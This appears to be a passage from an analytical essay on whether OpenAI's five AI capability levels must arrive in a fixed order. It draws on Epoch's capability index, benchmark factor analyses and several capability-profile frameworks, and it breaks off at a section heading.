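ThakiCloud's *Yang Zhilin's Vision*, a company blog post summarising Yang's ideas, notes that reinforcement learning improves a model at specific tasks but that the improvement is still hard to transfer to other tasks. Programming suits this kind of training because a computer can check the results, which The AI Corner gives as the reason coding agents improved so fast. It also reports that Yang regarded coding as only the fingertips of the hand.

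Few other jobs come with automatic tests. People could write practice tasks and grading methods for law, then accounting, then buying office furniture, but this would take a very long time. An AI that could design good training for itself might avoid this bottleneck.

Whether this would reverse levels 3 and 4 depends on what counts as innovation. An AI that writes thousands of routine practice tasks is helping to train AI, and so perhaps aiding in invention, but it hasn't invented anything. If level 4 requires results that are new to people, the AI would have to discover a better training method. Yang's suggestion is most plausible if aiding in invention is enough for level 4, but it is also least significant in that case.

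Agents (level 3) and innovators (level 4) also seem to depend on each other. An AI that improves training methods has to run experiments and respond to the results, which is what agents do, and agents may in turn need better training methods. Neither level could then come first as a whole, but AI could reach them in parts. A narrow agent that is good at programming could help to invent better training, which could produce an agent that works well in an ordinary office. AI would then reach part of level 3, then part of level 4, and then the rest of level 3.

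### A partial order in place of a ladder

People who reject the ladder can still accept that AI must gain some abilities before others, even if some pairs can come in either order. Mathematicians call this a partial order. When you get dressed, for example, socks go on before shoes and a shirt before a jacket, but either the shirt or the socks can go on first.

For AI, we can write A < B to mean that nobody can reach B without A. If A < B and B < C, then A < C. A < B and B < A can't both hold, which is why the circular dependency between agents and innovators had to be broken. The levels form a ladder if every pair is related in one direction or the other, and only a partial order if some pairs aren't related at all.

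In one possible version, a model first learns language from a large amount of text, which makes both chatbots and ordinary reasoning possible. Ordinary reasoning here means reasoning good enough to make a plan and notice when it fails. If it improves to doctorate level, it makes innovators possible. Combined with training in the use of tools, it produces agents, and many agents working together make organisations possible. In this version, agents don't require doctorate-level reasoning, and innovators don't require agents.

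This version requires only that reasoners come before innovators and agents before organisations. OpenAI's five levels could otherwise come in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Each requirement halves that number, leaving 30 orders, including OpenAI's. Every further dependence rules out more orders. Each row of this table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Orders still possible |
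| --- | --- |
| None | 120 |
| Innovators need reasoners, and organisations need agents | 30 |
| Organisations need innovators | 15 |
| Agents need reasoners | 10 |
| Everything else needs chatbots | 2 |
| Innovators need agents | 1 |

Given the first five rows, the only open question is whether agents or innovators come first, so the disagreement between the two camps could be quite small. Someone who accepts most of OpenAI's dependencies and rejects one no longer believes the levels have a fixed order, but would still make nearly the same forecasts as someone who does.

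The table counts only sequences in which no two levels arrive together. Ties are also possible, and some commenters on Manheim's post expected certain levels to merge.

### The defenders' reply

OpenAI's defenders can answer that Manheim took the list too literally. It describes the general-purpose products that OpenAI expected to build, so neither a program that excels at one scientific job nor a human shopkeeper is a counterexample. The company also presented the order only as a best guess.

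This reply is partly right. A forecast of the usual sequence can be useful even if other sequences are possible. Restricting the forecast to products also makes it more likely to come true, because a company that already has a good reasoner will normally build its agents on it. Customers may therefore never see an agent that can't reason, even if somebody could make one.

However, accepting this reply means giving up the claim that each level strictly depends on the one before, and some of the conclusions people might want to draw from the levels rely on that claim. Suppose a government sees that no AI can yet work unsupervised for several days. It can safely assume that AI inventions are still some way off if innovators need agents, but not if the order is only OpenAI's best guess about its own products, because the inventions could then come first.

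## The case that the levels are degrees of one ability

In his criticism, Manheim saw the five levels as separate things, but two people who commented on his post thought that some of them were hard to tell apart and would arrive together.

One commenter would be surprised to see agents (level 3) without organisations (level 5), because a language model that could carry out long tasks would also have the speed and recall to outdo a human worker from the start. Reasoning (level 2) and innovation (level 4) seemed linked to the commenter too, though more loosely. If an AI could do one but not the other, the commenter expected the missing ability to follow very soon.

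The other commenter suggested that hard reasoning may require agentic behaviour. Someone working on an unfamiliar problem has to choose what to try, notice a dead end and change course, much as an agent does when it acts on the world. An agent may also be able to coordinate copies of itself, because if it can split up a long job and check each part, it has most of what it needs to hand the parts to copies. Even if brilliant reasoning is harder to achieve than agency, agents might arrive so late that the first ones already reason brilliantly.

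These claims leave little order in OpenAI's roadmap. If levels 3 and 5 arrive together, the order can hold only if level 4 arrives with them. If levels 2 and 4 arrive together, level 3 must arrive with them for the same reason. If both are true, levels 2 to 5 must all arrive at about the same time for the order to hold.

A simple explanation for such merging could be that the levels are different amounts of one ability. Neither commenter went that far, and the one who linked agents to organisations gave some evidence against it: a model may reason like a six-year-old on one problem and a 14-year-old on another, while remembering more doctorate-level facts than any human. But test scores give the idea a lot of support.

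### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Psychologists have argued about a similar question for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general factor was responsible. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a single dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. Psychologists still disagree about whether the general factor is a real mental capacity or only a convenient summary.

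Epoch AI publishes a comparable summary for AI models, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines scores from about 40 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI, into one number for each model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, *α*, determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases relative to difficulty. The curve is logistic, like the one METR uses to estimate time horizons.

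Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the test scores alone. Two models can be compared even if they were run on different tests, as long as enough other models link those tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch chose them so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using data on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They acknowledged that one number can't fully capture a model's capabilities, but wanted to see how well the simplest version would work. The formula worked well, explaining 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

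Models with higher index values also have longer time horizons, a measure that is closer to agency. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. If agency had little to do with the abilities that most benchmarks test, we would expect a much weaker relationship.

### An order of difficulty without dependence

Suppose two milestones lie on Epoch's scale: translating legal contracts, with a difficulty of 140, and designing footbridges, at 155. Both have a slope of 0.2. These numbers are invented, but the scores follow from the formula.

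| Model's capability | Expected score on contracts | Expected score on footbridges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 50% | 5% |
| 150 | 88% | 27% |
| 160 | 98% | 73% |

If the pass mark is 50%, a model passes the contract test at a capability of 140 and the footbridge test at 155, so as capability rises, AI will always pass the contract test first. But designing a footbridge doesn't require translating a contract, and the formula for the footbridge score doesn't include the contract score.

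OpenAI's levels could be ordered in the same way. Agents might reliably appear before innovators because innovation requires more of the same general ability, even if it doesn't require agency. In that case, banning agents would delay AI inventions only if the ban also slowed the growth of general ability.

Even on a single scale, the order can depend on the pass mark. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. By the formula, a model reaches 20% on WeirdML first, at a capability of about 128, compared with about 139 for ARC-AGI. But it reaches 80% on ARC-AGI first, at about 152, compared with about 163 for WeirdML. The order would be the same at every pass mark if all the slopes were equal, or if every curve jumped straight from 0% to 100%, as in a Guttman scale.

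### How closely benchmark scores agree

A simpler way to look for a general ability is to check whether different benchmarks rank models in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks give the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. When it sorted them into maths, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs across categories, so a model's rank on a maths test, for example, typically predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as its rank on another maths test.

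Other research points the same way:

- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. It treats this as strong evidence for a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.
- *PACE* (2026) suggests why tests of agents might agree with tests that involve no action. Fixing real software, for example, requires planning, writing code and checking it, and cheaper tests already measure all of these.
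- *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) studied AI agents doing scientific work. Models with higher reasoning ability did better in all 16 combinations of setting and problem scope, although the effect was 12 times as strong in some combinations as in others.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* went further with a principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then another that captures the most of what remains. The first component captured about half the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it measures how well a model does across the benchmarks in general.

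The second component was only borderline significant when Epoch compared it with components from random data. But it is the most interesting result for the five levels, because it separates agentic tasks from the hardest mathematics. These are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
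| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |

A model with a high value on this component is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and very hard maths, than expected from its general capability. The five models with the highest values were two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 had the lowest value, followed by GPT-4o-mini, two versions of GPT-4o and o4-mini. The component is called "Claudiness" because a colleague of the analyst immediately recognised the pattern as "Claude".

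GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini are at the same end of the component even though GPT-5 is far more capable. The component therefore describes a model's relative strengths rather than its overall capability, and GPT-5 could still beat an older Claude model at agentic tasks. But if the levels were purely degrees of one ability, models of equal general capability would differ only by chance, and one company's models wouldn't repeatedly be at the same end.

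Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found in May that recent Claude models still did better at software engineering than their general scores implied. The weakness in maths may be disappearing, since the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

### Deep and contingent generality

Epoch considered two explanations for the large general component. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise or fail to raise this ability, and raising it improves their model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers have to improve each one separately. They work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

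AI's history contains examples that resemble each world. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, was better than any human at Go but could do nothing else, which suggests the contingent world. Early large language models looked more like the deep world, because learning to predict text from the web made them better than specialised programs at many language tasks.

Benchmark scores would look almost the same whether they reflected one ability or several separate abilities that developers were improving at the same time. Suppose a company has one team working on chemistry and another on poetry, and neither team's work helps the other. Its models might score 20 in chemistry and 30 in poetry one year, 40 and 50 the next, and 60 and 70 the year after. The two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, but only because the company funded both teams.

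In the deep world, OpenAI's levels arrive in order of how much general ability they require, whatever any company wants. In the contingent world, the order depends partly on what companies pay for, so a company that moved its budget from agents to scientific discovery could reach level 4 before level 3.

Epoch saw the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced maths as a side effect. Epoch considered developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, since a company in the deep world would have less reason to buy practice tasks for each industry. But a company might buy such data and find that it also improves the model at everything else.

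A better test would be a benchmark for some unusual skill that no developer had trained for. If models with high general scores also did well on it, that would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which skills are unusual. People are also more likely to notice benchmarks on which the best models do badly, which could make the models' abilities look more separate than they are.

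### Correlations from time and size

Newer models are better at nearly everything, so two abilities can correlate simply because both improve over time. Claude Opus 4.5 will outscore GPT-2 on almost any benchmark. Epoch warns that its correlations depend on the range of release dates, and that some are based on as few as five models.

Krakauer tested how much of the general component is due to models' release dates. He used 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths, coding and science. For each benchmark he fitted a straight line predicting a model's score from its release date, then analysed only how far each model was above or below the line. The general component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71. All ten correlations stayed positive. So models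 unusually good for their date at one of these subjects tend to be unusually good at the others, and release date explains only a small part of the agreement.

Krakauer also argues that models are becoming more specialised. The first component explained 92% of the variation on the five benchmarks among seven models from 2023 and early 2024, and 77% among seven from the middle of 2024. These samples are very small. Once he removed the general component, the scores mostly correlated negatively, at −0.24 on average, which he interpreted as a trade-off between abilities. But that average is not good evidence of a trade-off, because when five scores have nearly equal weights, removing the general component forces the remainders to add up to almost zero. They would correlate at about −0.25 on average even if they were pure noise.

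None of Krakauer's five benchmarks involves working independently for long. His result is good evidence that abilities in knowledge, maths and coding are correlated, but it doesn't show whether agency is correlated with them.

A model's size could also produce a general factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is often a stand-in for size, because larger models do better on almost every test. He built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. It removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on benchmarks not used to fit it better than existing methods based on scaling laws did.

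Separate abilities can share a cause, so this result doesn't show that the levels are degrees of one ability, though a defender of that view might welcome it. A developer who can improve everything by building a larger model has found a single cause of progress. Similarly, rich cities tend to have both good schools and good roads because they have money to spend on both, but a city with a limited budget can still build the roads first.

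### Adding people to the scale

The one-ability view is even harder to defend when the comparison includes humans. Average people solve about 77% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI, which tests abstract reasoning with coloured grids. Highly skilled people outside the relevant field score about 22% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Many AI models score higher on GPQA Diamond than on ARC-AGI. No single index can fit both patterns, because it would have to rank GPQA Diamond as harder than ARC-AGI for people but easier for models.

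In August 2026 a group of researchers therefore extended Epoch's index from one axis to four, and added nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts. In their version, each model or group has four abilities, and each benchmark gives its own weight to each ability. The formula adds up the weighted abilities, subtracts the benchmark's difficulty and turns the result into a score with the same logistic curve, adjusted for guessing. The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that best defined them:

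- Scientific knowledge and reasoning. The best models had passed every group of people, although the researchers thought this reflected broad recall more than an ability to do science.
- Agentic capabilities. The best models were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist.
- Fluid intelligence, which mostly means abstract puzzles. The best models had probably passed average people but were still below experts.
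- Older question-and-answer tests. Nobody had run the most typical of these on recent models, so this axis reveals little about them.

The four-axis version predicted held-out scores far better than the single index did. This is strong evidence against one ability shared by people and AI, but weaker evidence about AI alone, because some of the improvement must come from no longer putting people and models on the same scale.

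The data alone were also too thin to determine the axes. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and repeated runs of the same analysis produced different axes. They agreed on the axes only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

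The formula also allows a strong ability to make up for a weak one. If agency strictly depended on reasoning, an agent with no reasoning ability would fail however skilled it was with tools. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge. Their results therefore suggest that agency and scientific reasoning are partly separate, but don't show whether one depends on the other.

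### A scale without a proper unit

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, accepts that AI models that do well on some tasks tend to do well on others, but argues that nobody can say how much better one model is than another. A rise of one degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but a rise of one point on a capability index is not guaranteed to be the same increase in capability. He compares the index to IQ, where it makes little sense to ask whether going from 85 to 100 is the same increase in intelligence as going from 130 to 145.

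Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that this spacing comes from the choice of a logistic curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It fitted the scores about equally well and changed the overall picture only modestly. The assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape is a more serious problem, because without it the scores determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

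This criticism doesn't change the order of difficulty. If someone stretched the scale so that footbridges moved from 155 to 500, AI would still translate contracts first, and on the same dates. But we could no longer say that the step from reasoners to agents is smaller than the step from agents to innovators, unless we measured the steps in months or money, for example. The commenters' prediction that some levels will arrive almost together is still meaningful because it is about time, which has a unit.

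Lewis also suspects that the index has changed what it measures. It shows the pace of progress nearly doubling in the spring of 2024, a few months before o1. Around then, researchers began to publish many new benchmarks for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, and he estimates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. If the mix of tests shifted towards reasoning just as models got better at it, that shift could account for some of the apparent acceleration. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, and it would also fit a real acceleration recorded by better tests.

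### Abilities that the analysis can't detect

The ADeLe Team, which has developed its own method for evaluating AI, argues that the results of searches for a general factor depend too much on the choice of tests and models. Earlier studies of language models found one, two or three factors, depending on what they included. The team objects that Epoch's two-component analysis used mostly reasoning and maths benchmarks. Analysing such a selection is bound to produce a large component shared by reasoning and maths, and might miss an ability that only a few of the tests require.

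The choice of models also matters, because this kind of analysis can detect only abilities that vary among them. If every model in the sample has an ability, or none does, that ability can't explain why some models score higher than others. This is probably now true of conversation, which all the leading models do well, and of running a whole organisation, which none of them can do yet. An analysis of current models could therefore miss both the first and last levels on OpenAI's list. Adding older models that converse badly would make conversation detectable again, but it would also widen the range of release dates and so inflate the correlations.

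## The case for measuring capabilities on separate scales

If a single number can hide an ability altogether, one remedy is a capability profile, which scores each ability separately, much as a medical check-up gives separate results for blood pressure, weight and eyesight. A profile might show that an AI is excellent at mathematics, mediocre at planning and very poor at remembering last week's work. People who report progress this way don't need to decide whether agents come before innovators, because a system can move up any of the scales at any time.

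### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out Google DeepMind's scale from "emerging" to "superhuman". Levels above the lowest compare AI with adults who already have the relevant skill, so an AI's English writing is judged only against that of people fluent in English.

| Level | Standard | Specialist example | General-purpose example in 2023 |
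| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Emerging | Equals or slightly beats an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Outperforms everyone | AlphaFold | None |

The last two columns show generality, the framework's other main axis, which is the range of tasks on which a system reaches the standard. A general-purpose system gets the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 the leading chatbots were competent at short essays and simple programs but only at the emerging level on most other tasks, so they got level 1. Morris and colleagues didn't build a test and declined to specify how many tasks count as "most".

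These levels are ordered by definition, but only within a skill. An AI at the 95th percentile in algebra and the 60th in bookkeeping is rated expert at algebra and competent at bookkeeping, whichever it learned first. Morris and colleagues thought the order in which an AI gains skills could matter a great deal for safety, because one that became strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning might be dangerous, but they didn't predict which would come first.

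A separate table covers autonomy, with AI's role rising from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. Morris and colleagues did make predictions about this scale, because they thought that greater ability "unlocks" greater autonomy. They expected a fully autonomous agent to need virtuoso performance on most tasks. They thought a virtuoso specialist system might be enough for the expert role, in which AI leads the work and people help, as in their example of scientific discovery. AI could therefore lead research before it could act as a fully autonomous personal assistant, which reverses the order of OpenAI's levels 3 and 4. However, full autonomy is a much higher bar than the several days of work in OpenAI's level 3, and the reversal depends on specialist systems.

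### Ten faculties and a human baseline

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, proposed a more detailed profile, also at Google DeepMind. It has eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which covers actions as well as text and speech
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting habits

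Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

OpenAI's levels don't match the faculties on this list one to one. Reasoning is a faculty, but if Burnell and colleagues have divided the mind sensibly, a reasoner needs several more abilities to become an agent: planning (an executive function), control of a computer (part of generation) and the ability to notice its own errors (part of metacognition). Scientific discovery is a kind of problem solving, and cooperation, which an organisation of many agents would need, is part of social cognition.

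Some capabilities in the profile still depend on others. Burnell and colleagues describe problem solving as relying heavily on planning, reasoning and learning within the task, so a system that was bad at all three could hardly be good at problem solving.

Researchers would give the AI and a large sample of adults the same tasks, instructions and tools. The sample should represent the population, except that everyone must have finished secondary school or the equivalent. The AI's score for each faculty is the percentage of the sample that it outperforms. The tasks should stay secret so that no AI can have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check the results.

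This comparison differs from the one in 2023, and the choice of comparison group can change which ability seems to be ahead. An AI that reads Welsh badly would still beat most British adults, who can't read it at all, but it would do poorly against people who can. Its Welsh might therefore look better than its arithmetic when the comparison is with all British adults, but worse when each ability is compared only with people who have it.

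Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to have uneven profiles across ten faculties. A system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some ordinary tasks, however good it was at the rest, while one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations. But the only profiles they present are three hypothetical ones, and they found large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

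They also acknowledged that nobody had established how the faculties relate to practical work. They had good theoretical reasons to expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, but wanted experiments to confirm it. Anyone arguing that one of OpenAI's levels depends on another would need those experiments, and a profile doesn't replace them.

### Scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores real AI models on ten abilities, each worth ten percentage points. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from about a century of test results.

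| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | +7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | +6 |
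| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **+30** |

The totals suggest that AI went from a quarter of the way to AGI to more than half. The separate scores show that almost two-thirds of the gain came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing, while the ability to store new memories stayed at zero. They also fit the first step of OpenAI's roadmap, since GPT-4 scored six points for reading and writing but none for reasoning. GPT-4 could reason a little, but not well enough to meet the standard in the tests. However, two models from one company are weak evidence for an order.

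On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues show scores only for the same two models, both of which newer models have overtaken. The profile also leaves out much of what OpenAI's upper levels cover. Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure the abilities of an educated individual, and warn that their score doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate.

The OECD published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025, with nine scales that include language, problem solving, creativity, social interaction and the handling of objects. Each scale has five levels, with level 5 roughly equal to human ability. The OECD put the leading systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. As with Google DeepMind's performance levels, the order applies within each scale, so the indicators do not specify whether creativity or problem solving will reach level 5 first.

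### Dividing agency into parts

None of these profiles has a score for agency as a whole, and agency may itself be several things. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, divide it into four dimensions, each with grades from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy is how far a system can act without direction or supervision.
- Efficacy is how much it can affect its surroundings. The grade depends both on how much control the system has and on where it acts. Limited control earns a 1 in a simulation, a 2 if people have to carry out the system's suggestions, and a 3 in the physical world.
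- Goal complexity runs from one simple goal to many subgoals that the system must balance and put in order. At grade 5, it can also set goals of its own.
- Generality runs from one speciality to every cognitive task that people can do.

Their grades for AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 show how the scheme works:

| Dimension | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | 3: chooses its own moves, but people start and end the games | 2: writes its own answers, but people set the tasks and check the results |
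| Efficacy | 1: affects only a simulated board | 2: affects the world through its readers |
| Goal complexity | 2: has one goal, winning, which takes a complex series of moves | 3: handles many complicated requests |
| Generality | 1: plays Go | 3: works in several fields |

Neither AlphaGo nor ChatGPT-3.5 is more of an agent overall, because AlphaGo scores higher on autonomy and ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher on every other dimension. By contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, at 3, 3, 4 and 3, at least equals both systems on every dimension. Waymo's self-driving car scores 4, 4, 4 and 2, so it is more autonomous than Claude but less general.

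The grades depend on judgement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that ChatGPT-3.5 lacks the kind of reasoning that could break down very complex requests, yet the definition of grade 3 includes breaking a complex goal into subgoals. A stricter judge might give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2, the same as AlphaGo.

Dimensions can be measured separately even when they affect one another, just as a pilot reads speed and altitude from separate dials though a dive changes both. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think better reasoning may greatly increase both autonomy and goal complexity, and that better memory lets an agent pursue longer plans. So someone who uses their scheme can still agree with Sam Altman that reasoning makes agents possible.

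Lassiter and Bent instead divide agency into five parts and collect ways to measure each: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. For example, one index of skill with tools adds 1 point when an agent uses the best tool, subtracts 1 when it misuses a tool and half a point when it ignores a better one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that used the best tool seven times out of ten, misused a tool twice and ignored a better one once would score 0.45. It could improve that score without becoming more autonomous.

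### Autonomy as a design choice

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the level of autonomy depends on the role that the developer leaves for the user. For the essay's example agent, which researches the economic impact of generative AI, there are five such roles:

1. As an operator, the user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms and writes summaries on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user divides the tasks with the agent and can take over its share at any time.
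3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences, but the agent runs the project.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for something consequential.
5. As an observer, the user can read the agent's logs and switch it off, but has no other control.

This seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's view that greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but both can be right, because an agent that is free to act alone may still do the job badly.

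The essay proposes measuring the least help an agent needs to reach a chosen success rate on a set of tasks. Evaluators first let the agent attempt the tasks alone. If it falls short, they try again with a user who gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate.

OpenAI's level 3, in Bloomberg's wording, mixes capability with autonomy. A company might fail to reach it because its model makes too many mistakes, or only because the company requires a person to approve every payment. The essay gives a similar example from safety testing. One agent earns money entirely on its own, and another needs a user to click "approve" first. Only the first would pass a test of full independence, although the two are about equally risky.

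### Turning a profile back into a ladder

It is possible to measure abilities separately and still end up with levels. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, criticises AI companies' ladders for describing levels without saying how to measure them. His alternative borrows its name from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they use. It scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes, and each of the upper levels has a minimum score for every axis except physical embodiment, which is optional. These are five of the minimums:

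| Axis | AAI-2, "self-improving AI" | AAI-3, "baby AGI" | AAI-4, "full AGI" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Generality | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Planning | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Memory | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Coordination | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Among other requirements, an AAI-2 system must keep at least 80% of its overall score for a week while its software environment changes and nobody repairs it.

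Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, states the rule for the axes more generally. A system is at level *l* only if *F*ₐ ≥ *θ*ₐ,ₗ for every axis *a*, where *F*ₐ is the system's score on that axis and *θ*ₐ,ₗ is the minimum for level *l*. On the Kardashev-style scale, the minimums rise on every required axis from AAI-2 to AAI-4, so any system that meets all the minimums for AAI-4 also meets all those for AAI-3 and AAI-2. This order follows from the numbers Chojecki chose, so no discovery about AI could overturn it.

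The order of the levels also doesn't show the order in which abilities develop. Two companies might both reach AAI-2 and then AAI-3, even though one improved memory last and the other improved coordination last.

A system with uneven abilities fits badly on such a ladder. An AI might score 0.95 on nine axes, including the ability to revise itself, but 0.40 on memory. It would fail AAI-2, which requires 0.50 for memory, and also AAI-0 and AAI-1, which are for systems that don't revise themselves at all. Read strictly, the scale has no level for this AI, although the ten scores describe it well. Chojecki regards the separate scores as primary and a combined score as optional.

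### Objections to profiles

Profiles are hard to communicate, which is the most practical complaint about them. Ten percentiles don't fit in a headline the way "OpenAI is about to reach level 2" does. However, most people who choose an AI need only part of its profile. A hospital that wants help with X-rays should care about vision and can ignore musical ability. Morris and colleagues suggest that developers list a model's mix of performance levels in its documentation, where customers and policymakers could look up what concerns them.

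Readers may still have to choose between rival schemes, because more measurement won't settle a disagreement about what to measure. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the leading definitions of AGI measure different quantities, so the same system can count as AGI under one definition but not another. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim that current AI is AGI if the standard was performance on tasks, but not if it was a human-like profile of abilities.

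Another objection is that the weights are arbitrary. Reynolds (2025) points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* that, under equal weights, an AI that scores 90% for speed and 0% for storing memories gets nine points for its speed. He doubts that a system which can't retain anything new is generally intelligent. How the scores are combined matters even more than the weights. If storing memories counted double, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 52%. If we multiplied the ten scores together, as Chojecki's index does in a weighted form, the total would fall to zero.

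But a profile needs weights only when its scores are combined into a total, and even then some systems rank in the same order whatever positive weights are chosen. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities, so no positive weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The order of AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 does depend on the weights, so it is more accurate to say that each is ahead in some respects.

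The choice of scales is harder to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues count planning as reasoning, while Burnell and colleagues count it as an executive function. Splitting an ability into two scales can also make it look more important. Hendrycks and colleagues give memory three of their ten scales and reasoning only one, so memory can add up to 30 points to a system's score and reasoning only 10.

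A profile of today's scores can't show whether agents or AI inventions will come first. OpenAI's levels suggest an answer, but it is only useful if their order is right. A forecaster who starts from a profile has to state separately how one ability will affect another, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do for reasoning and autonomy. Each of those claims can then be wrong without invalidating the others. Extending the trend in each score is a poor substitute for these claims. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing memories, so extending that trend would give a forecast of zero indefinitely, even if someone invents a better kind of memory next year.

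## Does acting independently depend on reasoning?

Sam Altman claims that reasoners make agents possible, and existing agents already provide a lot of evidence on this. Whether he is right depends on the kind of agent, because some work without any reasoning and others probably need it.

### Agents that don't reason

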